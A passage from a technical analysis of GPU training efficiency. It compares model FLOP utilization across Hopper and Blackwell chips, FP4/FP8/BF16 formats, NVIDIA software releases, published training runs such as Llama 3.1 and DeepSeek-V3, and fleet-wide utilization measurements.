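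The GB300's extra FP4 throughput seems to have contributed little to the 405B result. The GB300 was 24% faster than the GB200 both in NVFP4, where its peak is 50% higher, and in ordinary FP8, where the peaks are equal. Its greater power and memory can explain both gains, in which case the higher FP4 peak mainly lowered the calculated utilization. For the 70B model the extra throughput may have helped, since the GB300's lead was 52% in NVFP4 and 27% in MXFP8. But the GB200 runs split each matrix between two GPUs and the GB300 runs did not. This could also explain the larger lead in NVFP4, because the communication that splitting requires is harder to overlap with shorter multiplications.

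### Mixture-of-experts models

MoE models gain less from lower precision, as one would expect from the smaller share of their time that goes to matrix multiplication.

| Model and GPU | Change of format | Throughput (TFLOP/s) | MFU | Low-precision share |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V3, GB300 | BF16 to MXFP8 | 961 to 1,088 | 38.4% to 21.8% | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek-V3, GB200 | BF16 to MXFP8 | 782 to 1,003 | 31.3% to 20.1% | 0.44 |
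| Nemotron 3 Super, GB300 | MXFP8 to NVFP4 | 831 to 864 | 16.6% to 5.8% | 0.06 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, GB200 | MXFP8 to NVFP4 | 600 to 610 | 12.0% to 6.1% | 0.03 |

*DeepSeek-V3 results are from release 25.11 and Nemotron 3 Super results from release 26.08.*

DeepSeek-V3 gained 13% on the GB300 with an unchanged layout. The 28% gain on the GB200 is less informative because part of it may come from a change in layout. The BF16 run used four pipeline stages and spread the experts over 64 GPUs, while the MXFP8 run used eight stages and 32 GPUs.

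Lower precision raised the throughput of Nemotron 3 Super, an MoE model from NVIDIA, by only 4% on the GB300 and 2% on the GB200, with matching layouts in NVIDIA's tables. Its MFU on the GB300 fell by almost two-thirds, because the chip's peak throughput tripled while the model's actual throughput barely rose.

A share of 0.06 does not mean that matrix multiplication took only 6% of the step. The estimate is net of any work that the new format adds. If a share *g* of the old step really speeds up by a factor of *k*, and the new format adds overhead equal to a share *q* of the old step, the formula returns

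estimated share = *g* − *q* / (1 − 1/*k*).

For example, NVFP4 on the GB300 could have tripled the speed of operations that took 30% of the step time, while adding overhead equal to 16% of the step time. Throughput would still have risen by 4%. The same gain could have come from a run in which very little work moved to NVFP4, and the published figures are not enough to tell which happened.

Delays in launching kernels could have the same effect. NVIDIA's tuning guide lists a small gain from FP8 as a common sign that the CPU is delaying the GPU.

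### Where the time goes

The estimates of *g* and *q* depend on what an FP4 training step does besides multiplying. NVIDIA designed its recipe, described in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), more for accuracy than for speed, and several parts of it add work outside the FP4 multiplications.

Before each multiplication, software has to convert the inputs from BF16 to FP4, a step called quantization. This involves little arithmetic per number, so memory bandwidth usually limits its speed. NVFP4 includes a scale for the whole matrix, which slows quantization because the GPU must read the matrix twice, once to find its largest value and again to scale and round the numbers.

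Suppose a layer processes 16,384 tokens, each represented by 4,096 numbers. Reading this matrix twice in BF16 and writing it once in NVFP4 moves about 306 MB, which takes 38 microseconds on a GB200. The cost relative to the multiplication depends on the width of the layer's output:

| Output width | Multiplication in BF16 | Multiplication in FP4 | FP4 with quantization | Speedup over BF16 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
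| 4,096 | 220 µs | 55 µs | 93 µs | 2.4 |
| 16,384 | 880 µs | 220 µs | 258 µs | 3.4 |

*Calculated at peak arithmetic rates and full memory bandwidth, ignoring the weights.*

Quantization takes a smaller share of the time in a wider layer, which uses each converted number more often, but adding tokens leaves that share unchanged because both quantization and multiplication lengthen in the same proportion. Panferov, Schultheis and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Quartet II* when they timed linear layers on a B200, including their own quantization kernels. FP4 gave no speedup over BF16 at the layer sizes typical of models below 3 billion parameters. For a 22-billion-parameter model, the speedup reached 2.5, compared with a theoretical 4.

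Training also needs many matrices in two forms, because the forward pass multiplies along their rows and the backward pass along their columns. Each block of 16 numbers lies along the direction of multiplication, so the second copy needs its own blocks and scales. For weights, NVIDIA's recipe avoids inconsistent copies by giving each 16-by-16 square a single scale, but the software still has to arrange the numbers in both orders.

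Whole-matrix scaling also makes multiprocessors wait, because it depends on the largest value in the matrix. Each multiprocessor can find the maximum of its own piece, but none can finish converting its numbers until the GPU has combined all the partial results. Panferov and colleagues call this a global barrier, which prevents a single kernel from doing the whole conversion.

Even with a scale for each block, one very large value can push its neighbours towards zero. The recipe reduces this problem with a random Hadamard transform, which spreads a large value over a group of 16 numbers by adding and subtracting them, with some signs flipped at random. The recipe transforms both inputs of the multiplication that produces the weight gradients, so the transform cancels out apart from rounding errors.

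Transforming the matrix in the example above takes about 2 billion FLOPs, or less than a microsecond of arithmetic at the BF16 peak. But a separate kernel that reads the matrix from memory and writes the transformed version back takes about 34 microseconds, nearly as long as the quantization.

Training diverged when NVIDIA converted every linear layer to FP4, so its recipe keeps about 15% of them in BF16 or MXFP8, mostly near the end of the network. Attention, the output layer and normalization also stay in higher precision.

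A small share of slow layers can remove much of the benefit. If every linear layer previously ran in FP8, moving 15% of the arithmetic to BF16 doubles the time for that part:

| Treatment of the sensitive 15% | Speedup over FP8, GB200 | Speedup over FP8, GB300 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Convert to FP4 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Keep in FP8 | 1.74 | 2.31 |
| Move to BF16 | 1.38 | 1.71 |

*Speedup of the linear layers alone, at peak rates.*

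Matrix multiplication takes about 70% of the step in Llama 3.1 405B, according to Yan and colleagues, and NVFP4 multiplication ran 1.87 times as fast as FP8 in the kernel benchmarks. With no overhead, switching to NVFP4 would therefore make the step 32% shorter. The measured reduction on the GB200 was 27%, so extra quantization, transforms and high-precision layers seem to have added only about 5% of the FP8 step time. If 15% of the linear layers had moved to BF16, the reduction would have been about 19% even without any other overhead, so the benchmark run probably kept fewer layers in BF16 than the recipe recommends.

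In a large dense model, most of the shortfall comes from operations that the change in precision doesn't speed up and from matrix multiplication kernels that run slightly less than twice as fast. Time spent converting between precisions matters more in narrow layers.

### Recovering the lost speed

Several groups found ways to reduce these overheads in 2026. Panferov and colleagues split quantization into two kernels to avoid reading the whole matrix twice. The first kernel rounds the numbers to FP4 using temporary scales with a wider range, and records the largest value as it goes. Once that value is known, the second kernel adjusts only the scales, one for every 16 numbers. This reduces memory traffic by about 20% in theory, and the second kernel takes less than a tenth as long as the first.

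A simpler option is to leave out the parts of the recipe that slow training. In *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining*, Hu, Luschi and Balanca (2026) removed the Hadamard transform from NVIDIA's software and moved the 16 of 112 linear layers still in BF16 to FP4. These changes raised the throughput of an 8-billion-parameter model on one GB200 by 21.2%, from 3,212 to 3,894 tokens per second.

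This gain may not carry over to large runs. The timings imply that each step processed only 1,024 tokens, and the faster version used less than 8% of even the BF16 peak. Removing the transform and the BF16 layers saved about 56 milliseconds per step, but all the model's matrix multiplications would take only about 20 milliseconds at the BF16 peak. Most of the saving must have come from reducing kernel launches, memory traffic and other overhead, which take up a smaller share of a step with more tokens. The test also excluded the optimizer and communication between GPUs.

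The faster version was also unstable, with repeated spikes in training loss. Hu and colleagues used block scales with a wider range, which let them train more stably without the transform or BF16 layers. The wider range also let them update the whole-matrix scale only once every 50 steps. Blackwell does not support these scales in hardware, so they emulated the format in software and could not measure its speed directly.

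Fusion reduces memory traffic while keeping most of the recipe. Normally, one kernel writes its result to memory in BF16, and others read it back to apply an activation function, find the scales and pack the numbers. A fused kernel does this work while the data is still on the chip, then writes the FP4 input that the next multiplication needs. Hu compared several versions for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on GB200s. Some used MXFP4, which is the 4-bit counterpart of MXFP8 and has no whole-matrix scale.

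| Version | Tokens per second per GPU | Speedup over BF16 | Low-precision share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BF16 | 18,812 | 1.00 | none |
| NVFP4, NVIDIA's standard software | 27,622 | 1.47 | 0.43 |
| NVFP4, fused, whole-matrix scale | 32,491 | 1.73 | 0.56 |
| NVFP4, fused, separate scales for each tile | 33,244 | 1.77 | 0.58 |
| MXFP4, fused, with Hadamard transform | 37,247 | 1.98 | 0.66 |
| MXFP4, fused, no transform | 37,877 | 2.01 | 0.67 |

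Attention and the output layer stayed in BF16 in all of these runs, which left 72% of the arithmetic to convert to FP4. If that arithmetic took 72% of the time in a BF16 training step, FP4 could speed up training by a factor of at most 2.2, unless other work also became faster. The fastest version came close to this limit.

Fusion explains only part of the improvement, because the fused versions also processed twice as many texts at a time on each GPU, and the BF16 run recomputed more intermediate results. A better BF16 implementation might also achieve some of the fused kernels' reduction in memory traffic.

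The comparison does help separate how much each part of the recipe reduces throughput. Replacing the whole-matrix scale with one for each tile removes the wait for a global maximum, but it raised NVFP4 throughput by only 2%. Good scheduling can therefore hide most of that wait, and MXFP4's larger lead must have other causes, perhaps including its smaller number of scale factors. Adding a Hadamard transform inside a fused kernel reduced throughput by 1.7% in MXFP4 and 4.1% in NVFP4. Keeping the last four of 32 blocks in BF16 reduced it by 2.0% in NVIDIA's standard software. These reductions are much smaller than the 21.2% from the test with 1,024 tokens per step.

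The fastest version also had the highest final training loss, so choosing by throughput alone would mean picking the wrong recipe. The transform removed much of the excess loss and reduced speed by 1.7%.

### How the denominator changes the result

All of the declines so far are calculated against the peak throughput of the lowest precision in the run. Utilization falls less, or not at all, when it is calculated against the mixed-precision peak, which accounts for the arithmetic that stays in BF16.

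In the 405B runs on the GB200, attention and the output layer make up about 4% of the arithmetic. If they stayed in BF16 and everything else ran in NVFP4, the mixed-precision peak was

1 / (0.04/2,500 + 0.96/10,000) ≈ 8,900 TFLOP/s,

which is 11% below the FP4 peak. The same method gives about 4,800 TFLOP/s for the MXFP8 run. NVIDIA does not list which other layers stayed in BF16, so the table also includes a case in which the NVFP4 run kept 15% of the remaining arithmetic there, as in the published recipe.

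| Denominator | MXFP8 run | NVFP4 run | Relative change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BF16 peak for both runs | 79% | 109% | +37% |
| Peak of the lowest precision | 39.7% | 27.2% | −32% |
| Mixed-precision peak, 4% in BF16 | 41% | 30% | −26% |
| Mixed-precision peak, 15% of the rest also in BF16 | 41% | 42% | +2% |

*The same two runs of Llama 3.1 405B on GB200s, with delivered throughput of 1,983 and 2,716 TFLOP/s per GPU.*

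The same pair of runs can therefore show a 37% rise in utilization, a 32% fall or almost no change. With the BF16 peak as a fixed denominator, utilization changes in proportion to throughput.

The mixed-precision peak is best suited to judging how well software runs a given recipe. Measured against that peak in Hu's tests, NVIDIA's standard NVFP4 software reached 29% utilization and the fastest fused version reached about 40%, compared with 44% for BF16. Better kernels therefore recovered most of the apparent loss of utilization.

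But utilization measured against the mixed-precision peak can rise while training slows down, because moving more layers from FP4 to BF16 lowers that peak. The FP4 peak makes utilization look too low, because it counts arithmetic that has to stay in BF16 as though it could run four times as fast. An estimate of training compute that multiplies a peak by a utilization figure must use the same convention for both. For example, combining the GB200's FP4 peak of 10,000 TFLOP/s with the 39.7% utilization measured in MXFP8 would overstate the throughput of the NVFP4 run by 46%.

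## Evidence from the same hardware over time

If utilization is low on a new chip only because programmers have not yet optimized their software for it, utilization should rise on the same chip as the software improves. It rose on both Hopper and Blackwell, by amounts that depended on the model and on how poor the initial software was.

### Hopper from 2023 to 2026

Patel and Nishball compared successive versions of NVIDIA's training software on 128 H100s. Between January and December 2024, MFU for GPT-3 175B rose from 34% to 54% in BF16 and from 29.5% to 39.5% in FP8. They attribute the gains to better matrix multiplication kernels and to communication routines that occupy fewer multiprocessors, leaving more free to compute.

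The kernels probably mattered more than communication, because the time saved per token was about 2.5 times as large in BF16 as in FP8, and faster communication should have saved a similar amount in both. Better software therefore widened the MFU gap between the formats. Switching from BF16 to FP8 lowered MFU by 13% in January and 27% in December.

NVIDIA's released software lagged behind its benchmark results. In late 2023, NVIDIA reported up to 797 TFLOP/s per H100 for GPT-3 175B in MLPerf, or 40% of the FP8 peak. In July 2024, NVIDIA's *Performance Summary* listed a similar 771 TFLOP/s for the released software on 128 GPUs.

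By June 2024, NVIDIA had reached 904 TFLOP/s, or 46% utilization, in MLPerf on 512 H100s. This was 27% more than a year earlier, which puts the earlier result at roughly 712 TFLOP/s, or 36%. One of the improvements was to shift power from the chip's L2 cache to its multiprocessors, which raised the clock speed within the same power budget and made training 4% faster.

After 2024, dense models gained very little. Patel and Nishball found a slight improvement for Llama 3 8B between November 2024 and April 2025. For Llama 3 70B on 64 H100s, NVIDIA listed 1,633 tokens per second per GPU in December 2024 and the same figure in April 2026. Llama 3.1 405B gained 4.5% in the 18 months to June 2026. Room for improvement was limited because an H100 sustained only about 74% of its peak even when it was only multiplying large BF16 matrices.

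Throughput for MoE models kept rising on the same chip. DeepSeek-V3 on 1,024 H100s went from 230 TFLOP/s in July 2025 to 338 in September, more than two years after companies began deploying Hopper in large numbers. A chip's software can therefore still be immature for some kinds of models after it has matured for others.

### DeepSeek-V3 on Blackwell

NVIDIA numbers its software releases by year and month, so its tables give a dated record for DeepSeek-V3.

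| Release | GB200 | GB300 | Changes in settings |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 25.07 | 606 (12.1%) | none | Ordinary FP8, batch of 2,048 texts |
| 25.09 | 899 (18.0%) | none | Token dropping |
| 25.11 | 1,003 (20.1%) | 1,088 (21.8%) | MXFP8, batch of 4,096, no token dropping, no multi-token prediction |
| 26.02 | 1,028 (20.6%) | 1,199 (24.0%) | Multi-token prediction restored |
| 26.04 | 1,090 (21.8%) | 1,290 (25.8%) | None listed |
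| 26.06 | 1,292 (25.8%) | 1,648 (33.0%) | Smaller micro-batch on the GB300 |
| 26.08 | 1,276 (25.5%) | 1,635 (32.7%) | None listed |

*Delivered throughput in TFLOP/s per GPU on 256 GPUs, with the share of the FP8 peak in brackets.*

Throughput doubled in 13 months on the GB200 and rose by half in nine months on the GB300. Some of the changes in settings affect the comparison. Token dropping discards tokens when an expert receives too many, which keeps matrix sizes fixed and makes training easier to speed up. Multi-token prediction adds a part to the model that predicts further ahead, and leaving it out reduces the arithmetic per token. Tokens per second would therefore be misleading, and TFLOP/s is the better measure.

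The change from ordinary FP8 to MXFP8 makes the early gain look smaller than it was. NVIDIA's figures for the GB200, all using block scales, rose from 601 TFLOP/s in release 25.07 to 738 in 25.09 and 1,003 in 25.11.

The low starting point had little to do with Blackwell, since utilization was just as low on the H100. In release 25.07, NVIDIA listed DeepSeek-V3 at 11.6% of the FP8 peak on the H100 and 12.1% on the GB200. By September, throughput had risen by 47% on the H100 and 48% on the GB200. NVIDIA had changed how it split the model across GPUs for both chips, and only the GB200 run used token dropping. Even so, the near-equal gains suggest that most of the early improvement came from learning to train this kind of model, rather than from learning to use a new chip.

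The largest later gain came in June 2026. NVIDIA attributes it to several changes besides the recording of whole training steps in CUDA Graphs:

- Faster routing of tokens to experts, and faster sorting, saved about 5%.
- Better overlap of expert communication with computation gave 8%.
- Moving work between pipeline stages, so that fewer GPUs waited, saved 4%.
- Attention and the output layer moved from 16-bit arithmetic to MXFP8.

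With the 8% from CUDA Graphs and merged kernels, the listed gains compound to about 27%. That equals the whole improvement on the GB300 and leaves nothing for 8-bit attention, so the individual figures probably overlap. Part of the gain also comes from the change in precision to MXFP8. Throughput rose by only 19% on the GB200. NVIDIA notes that recording whole steps takes extra memory, which the GB300 can spare without recomputing more intermediate results.

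Software gains this large can be mistaken for hardware gains. In NVIDIA's tables, the GB300's throughput is only 28% higher than the GB200's when both chips run software release 26.06. NVIDIA describes the GB300's 1,648 TFLOP/s as roughly three times the GB200's 606, "in a single generation", but those two figures come from software released 11 months apart. Software accounts for a factor of 2.1 in that comparison, and the newer chip for 1.3.

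Dense models needed less time to reach most of their gain. Llama 3.1 405B in ordinary FP8 ran at 665 tokens per second per GB200 in April 2025 and 843 in June 2026, raising MFU from about 34% to 43%. Most of that increase came by November 2025, when NVIDIA also doubled the number of GPUs and used a much larger batch. With those settings unchanged, throughput rose another 4% over the next seven months.

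NVFP4 software was still improving in 2026. From February to June, throughput for the 405B model on GB200s rose 8% in NVFP4 but did not rise in MXFP8. MFU in NVFP4 went from 27% to 29%, so the utilization gap between the two formats narrowed only slightly.

### Large gains from a poor start

Other training frameworks improved far more than NVIDIA's Megatron Core, the library behind the results above. NVIDIA reports a roughly sixfold gain for DeepSeek-V3 on GB300s in TorchTitan, PyTorch's training program, and a nearly tenfold gain in six months in JAX, a Google framework. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Sets New AI Training Records* gives the starting points for these gains.

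| Framework | Start | After optimization | MFU |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TorchTitan | 199 | 1,197 | 4% to 24% |
| JAX | about 105 | 1,025 | 2% to 21% |
| Megatron Core | 1,088 | 1,648 | 22% to 33% |

*TFLOP/s per GB300, with MFU against the FP8 peak. The JAX starting point is converted from 418 tokens per second.*

In January 2026, JAX started at a tenth of the throughput that Megatron Core had reached on the same GPU two months earlier. A tenfold gain from there mostly shows that the first version was barely usable for this model. Digital Citizen likewise calls TorchTitan's starting point an "unoptimised baseline". Extrapolating from either framework's gains would greatly exaggerate how much software can still increase the chip's throughput.

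The gap between frameworks matters to developers outside NVIDIA. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball complained that many performance features in NVIDIA's framework were not yet in PyTorch, and urged the company to port them within a month. In mid-2026, TorchTitan still delivered 27% less than Megatron Core.

### Why kernels have to be rewritten

On Blackwell, NVIDIA replaced Hopper's tensor core instructions, called WGMMA, with a different set called TCGEN05. PyTorch's *FlexAttention + FlashAttention-4* explains that FlashAttention-3 can't run on Blackwell because it relies on WGMMA. The new instructions also require some of the data to be in Blackwell's new tensor memory. A programmer can't port the kernel by swapping one instruction for another, because its whole schedule depends on where results are stored and which threads wait for them.

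Compilers could in principle spare programmers this work. FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool, lets researchers describe a new attention variant in a few lines and then generates the kernel, originally through the Triton language. On Hopper, it first ran at about 80% of FlashAttention-3's speed. Triton could not express the complex scheduling that Blackwell needs, so the gap to hand-written kernels widened. When the PyTorch developers switched FlexAttention from Triton to FlashAttention-4, the forward pass on a GB200 became 1.6 to 3.2 times as fast and the backward pass 1.9 to 2.3 times as fast. Researchers who experiment with new architectures can therefore lose more speed on a new chip than those who use standard attention.

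A mature open attention kernel took about as long to appear for Blackwell as for Hopper. Patel and Nishball's article implies two dates for the start of Hopper's mass deployment, January and May 2023. FlashAttention-3 came out 14 to 18 months later, in July 2024. NVIDIA described Blackwell as in full production in November 2024, and the FlashAttention-4 paper followed 16 months later, in March 2026. Its code was public earlier, so the practical delay was somewhat shorter.

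NVIDIA's own library lagged less. The company had already written new matrix multiplication and attention kernels for its first Blackwell results in MLPerf, also in November 2024, though FlashAttention-4 later outperformed one version of NVIDIA's attention kernel.

### Hopper and Blackwell at the same age

The table matches Hopper and Blackwell results by months since deployment, because comparing current results would put Blackwell at a disadvantage, as its software has had less time to improve. The count starts in January or May 2023 for Hopper and in November 2024 for Blackwell.

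| Test | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-3 175B, first MLPerf result, FP8 | 36% (months 1–5) | about 41% (month 0) |
| GPT-3 175B, released software, 128 GPUs, FP8 | 29.5% (months 8–12) | 39% (month 5) |
| Llama 3.1 405B, released software, FP8 | 40% (months 19–23) | 43% (month 19) |
| Llama 3.1 405B, newest format | 40% in FP8 (months 19–23) | 29% in NVFP4 (month 19) |

*MFU against the dense peak of the format. The first Blackwell figure is for the B200, with an FP8 peak of 4,500 TFLOP/s. The others are for the GB200.*

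At fixed precision, Blackwell's utilization started higher than Hopper's and stayed slightly ahead. With released software, the H100 took until July 2024, 14 to 18 months after deployment, to reach the 39% utilization on GPT-3 that NVIDIA listed for the GB200 in April 2025.

Several of these comparisons are rough. The first Blackwell figure comes from rounded speedups and compares 64 Blackwell GPUs with 512 Hopper GPUs. For the 405B model, the Hopper run used more than twice as many GPUs as the Blackwell run. Smaller clusters tend to have higher utilization, so both comparisons probably favor Blackwell. The dates are also imprecise, but this matters less. "Full production" usually comes before mass deployment, so Blackwell was probably younger at each point than the table shows, and correcting its age would make its curve look even better.

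Blackwell also had a head start in software, because Hopper had introduced FP8 and programmers already knew how to train with it. Comparing each chip in its newest format (NVFP4 for Blackwell, FP8 for Hopper) removes that advantage, and Blackwell's utilization is then 29%, against Hopper's 40%. Some of this gap may close, as NVFP4 entered NVIDIA's tables only in February 2026. But matching Hopper would require 36% higher throughput, and much of the training step does not speed up when precision falls.

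DeepSeek-V3 can't be used to compare Hopper and Blackwell at the same age, because it came out in December 2024, when Hopper was about two years old and Blackwell had barely arrived.

Benchmark performance can also mature before the systems are ready for long training runs. In August 2025, nine months after NVIDIA announced full production, Patel and Nishball reported that nobody had completed a large-scale training run on GB200 racks. They blamed immature software and unreliable NVLink connections inside the rack, and judged the rollout slightly slower than those of earlier generations.

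### Kernels written by AI

AI agents might shorten the wait for good kernels. *CAKE* (Ye, Huang et al., 2026) describes a system from NVIDIA and Carnegie Mellon University in which agents write kernels in a specially designed language. The language requires the agent to specify which threads do what, where data sits and what must wait for what. A checker can then identify a specific error before the kernel runs, whereas an ordinary test would only crash or show that the kernel is slow. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI has since surpassed.

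On a B200, the team compared the agents' kernels with 11 expert kernels, including ones for attention and low-precision matrix multiplication. Ten of the agents' kernels were at least as fast, and the last reached 96.5% of the expert version's speed. The agents could read the expert code, so this test measures how well they reproduce and refine a known solution.

In a harder test, the agents had to write a clustering kernel without seeing any existing low-level code. The best kernel from each of three runs had a median speed 1.14 times that of a tuned Triton baseline, after a median of 1.9 hours of work. Agents that wrote ordinary GPU code with the same budget reached 0.93 times the baseline. On Blackwell, Triton is a weaker standard than hand-written code.

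The result most relevant to the lag between generations comes from porting Alpha-MoE, a Hopper kernel that performs most of an MoE layer's computation in a single launch. The agents rewrote it for Blackwell, and the new version used 15–18% less GPU time than the kernels in an established library.

These results make a shorter lag likely but don't yet demonstrate one. Ye and colleagues published them in August 2026, 21 months after Blackwell entered full production, and had built the language from existing production kernels. Agents would start with few such examples on a chip with new instructions. Rubin may be an easier case because it can run Blackwell's kernels from the start.

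Ye and colleagues also tested their kernels when serving models, but not when training them. One kernel raised the output of GPT-OSS 120B by up to 7.6% on a single GPU but made no measurable difference on four. Faster kernels would not improve the communication schedule or the balance between pipeline stages, which also affect training speed. Improvements to those two contributed about 12% to DeepSeek-V3's speed in June 2026, and the team did not test agents on either.

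## Evidence from real training runs and GPU fleets

Benchmarks measure short stretches of training on working GPUs with carefully tuned settings. Real runs last for weeks, during which hardware fails, and few developers tune as thoroughly as NVIDIA. In published runs, utilization dropped from about 50% on A100s to about 40% on H100s and 21% on GB300s. The models, number formats and cluster sizes changed along with the chips, so these figures alone do not show how much of the drop comes from the hardware.

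### Published training runs

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B in BF16 on up to 16,384 H100s, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports an MFU of 38–43%, depending on the stage of training. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 in FP8 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that complies with export rules by cutting NVLink bandwidth from 900 GB/s to 400. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports an MFU of 39% or 44%, depending on how one counts attention. For Llama 4 Behemoth, an MoE model with 288 billion active parameters, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reports 390 TFLOP/s per GPU in FP8 on about 32,000 GPUs. Meta did not name the GPU, but it was probably the H100.

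The table also includes three other runs. Hagemann and colleagues calculated the MFU of Meta's first LLaMA model from its published speed. *Mecellem Models* (2026) describes further training of Qwen3 1.7B, a small dense model, on Turkish legal texts. Beam, from the company Reflection, is an MoE model with 501 billion parameters, 23.4 billion of them active.

| Model | Chips | Format | Type | TFLOP/s per GPU | MFU, BF16 peak | MFU, FP8 peak |
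|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaMA 65B (2023) | 2,048 A100s | 16-bit | Dense | 154 | 49% | not used |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 8,192 H100s | BF16 | Dense | 430 | 43% | not used |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 16,384 H100s | BF16 | Dense | 400 | 41% | not used |
| Llama 3.1 405B, long texts | 16,384 H100s | BF16 | Dense | 380 | 38% | not used |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2,048 H800s | FP8 | MoE | 385 | 39% | 19% |
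| Llama 4 Behemoth (2025) | 32,000, probably H100s | FP8 | MoE | 390 | 39% | 20% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, Turkish (2026) | up to 400 H100s | BF16 | Dense | about 200 | 20–21% | not used |
| Beam (2026) | 6,144 GB300s | mostly BF16 | MoE | about 470 | 21% | not used |

*Rates while training was running normally. Beam's MFU uses its developers' peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s.*

The two large FP8 runs delivered slightly less throughput per GPU than Llama 3.1 405B did in BF16. Utilization, measured against the peak of the format in use, was about 20% in the FP8 runs, compared with about 40% for Llama 3.1. Both FP8 runs trained MoE models, which have lower utilization anyway, and Behemoth used about twice as many GPUs as Llama 3.1, so both runs would probably have been even slower in BF16.

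DeepSeek-V3's utilization ranges from 35% to 44% of the same BF16 peak, depending on which FLOPs are counted. The training run processed 272.8 billion tokens per day, or 1,542 per second on each GPU. At six FLOPs per token for each of the model's 37 billion active parameters, that is 342 TFLOP/s, or 35% of peak. Counting attention between each token and the earlier ones raises it to 385 TFLOP/s, or 39%. DeepSeek's higher figure of 432 TFLOP/s, or 44%, also counts the half of the attention matrix that a causal mask discards, a convention DeepSeek attributes to NVIDIA's Megatron software.

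Beam's developers left attention out of their throughput calculation, so the comparable figure for DeepSeek-V3 is 342 TFLOP/s. Beam's throughput was 38% higher, on a chip with about 2.3 times the BF16 peak. But Beam ran mostly in BF16, so it missed any gain from FP8. Its throughput was also well below the 961 TFLOP/s per GPU that NVIDIA's software reached in NVIDIA's benchmarks, running DeepSeek-V3 in BF16 on the same type of GPU, the GB300.

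Immature software explains some of that shortfall. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a normalization kernel that occupied so many multiprocessors that communication between GPUs stalled. Replacing it shortened each step by 10%. When the developers moved to Blackwell, they also found an error in FlashAttention-4 that affected attention heads of size 256, so they switched the model to heads of size 128, which more kernels supported.

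Beam's MFU fell further in the next phase of training, to 13.7% with texts of 32,000 tokens and 7.7% with texts of 512,000. The actual drop was probably smaller, because these figures don't count the arithmetic for attention, which makes up a larger share of the total in longer texts.

The Turkish run also had an MFU of about 20% with a small dense model on H100s, so this level of utilization is not unique to Blackwell or MoE models. A 4-billion-parameter model in the same project reached 18.7%.

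### Time lost to failures

MFU usually covers only the time when training is running. During 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta recorded 466 interruptions and traced most of the 419 unexpected ones to hardware. Useful training still took up more than 90% of the elapsed time, so an MFU of 41% would average at least 37% of peak throughput over the whole period.

Beam lost much more. Of its 21.9 days of pretraining, 77% went into steps that contributed to the final model. The job recovered from interruptions 103 times. It typically resumed within ten minutes, but then took a median of 34 minutes to reach 90% of normal speed. In 19 cases it crashed again before it had fully sped up. These slow restarts reduced the average MFU from 21% to 18%.

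Multiplying 18% by the 77% of time that counted gives about 14%. The totals for the run give a similar result. Training a model with 23.4 billion active parameters on 23.8 trillion tokens takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Spread over 6,144 GPUs and 21.9 days, this is 287 TFLOP/s per GPU, or 13% of the peak. (The 21.9 days include 1.7 days when Reflection used the cluster for other work.)

Much of this loss came from inexperience with the system. Reflection restarted the run for the last fifth of its steps with better failure detection and a different schedule for saving progress, and the productive share of time rose from 73% to 92%.

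Reflection also trained on only 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack. The other eight ran less important jobs while serving as spares. The 6,144 GPUs used for training came from 96 racks containing 6,912, and the company's MFU excludes the spares even though a count of its chips would include them.

The GPU-hours reported for DeepSeek-V3 seem to include almost no downtime. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, or 1,543 tokens per second per GPU. That matches the speed during normal training, so either the run had almost no interruptions or DeepSeek calculated the GPU-hours from the time per step.

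### Utilization across fleets

Companies train many models besides their largest, and most never publish the results. Pedersen and colleagues measured utilization across NVIDIA's own clusters using counters built into the GPUs. Their measure, overall FLOP utilization (OFU), is the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores are active, multiplied by the clock speed as a share of its maximum. They used the same measure to get the 55% they gave for sustained multiplication on a GB200.

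OFU can be calculated without knowing the model or the number format, so a company can monitor every job without changing any training code. It differs from MFU because the counters also include padding and recomputed results. In tests with single matrix multiplications, OFU was usually 1–3 percentage points from the true utilization.

The team compared OFU with reported MFU in 608 training jobs that one NVIDIA research group ran on H100s in August and September 2025. The jobs used between 8 and 5,888 GPUs. Mean MFU was 25.1% of the BF16 peak and mean OFU was 25.0%. Within individual jobs, however, the two measures differed by an average of 6.2 percentage points.

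Larger jobs did not consistently have lower utilization. Jobs on 1,024 GPUs averaged 35%, those on 2,944 averaged 24% and those on 5,888 averaged 14%, but jobs on 256 GPUs averaged only 20%. The models differed too, so the number of GPUs may not explain the differences in utilization.

In a separate two-week review of several large internal clusters, training MFU averaged about 20%, compared with the 35–50% that Pedersen and colleagues describe as healthy. Only about a fifth of the workloads reported MFU, so the average doesn't cover the rest. These fleet figures are about half of what NVIDIA's best H100 benchmarks reach in BF16. The gap between everyday research on a mature chip and the benchmarks is thus larger than the gap between GPU generations in NVIDIA's tables.

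Some of the reported figures were wrong because the software had miscounted the model's FLOPs:

| Job | Reported MFU | OFU | MFU after correction | Cause |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 16-billion-parameter MoE model, 288 H100s | 54.3% | 25.6% | 18.5% | Counter assumed inputs to the experts were four times too wide |
| 8-billion-parameter hybrid MoE model, H100s | 24.5% | 15.6% | about 18% in later, similar runs | Counter treated every layer as attention plus a dense layer |
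| 8-billion-parameter image and video model, 256 GB200s | 26% | 34% | 33% | Counter left out recomputation |

The first job seemed to be one of the most efficient in the fleet because the software overcounted its arithmetic. Its model compressed each token from 2,048 numbers to 512 before sending it to the experts, but the software calculated the experts' arithmetic as if they received all 2,048, which roughly tripled the model's total. The error was concentrated in jobs on 288 GPUs, which had a mean reported MFU of 40%. Excluding those jobs lowers the overall mean from 25.1% to about 23%, based on the remaining 543 jobs.

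The third case isn't really an error, because MFU excludes recomputation. The 33% measures how busy the hardware was.

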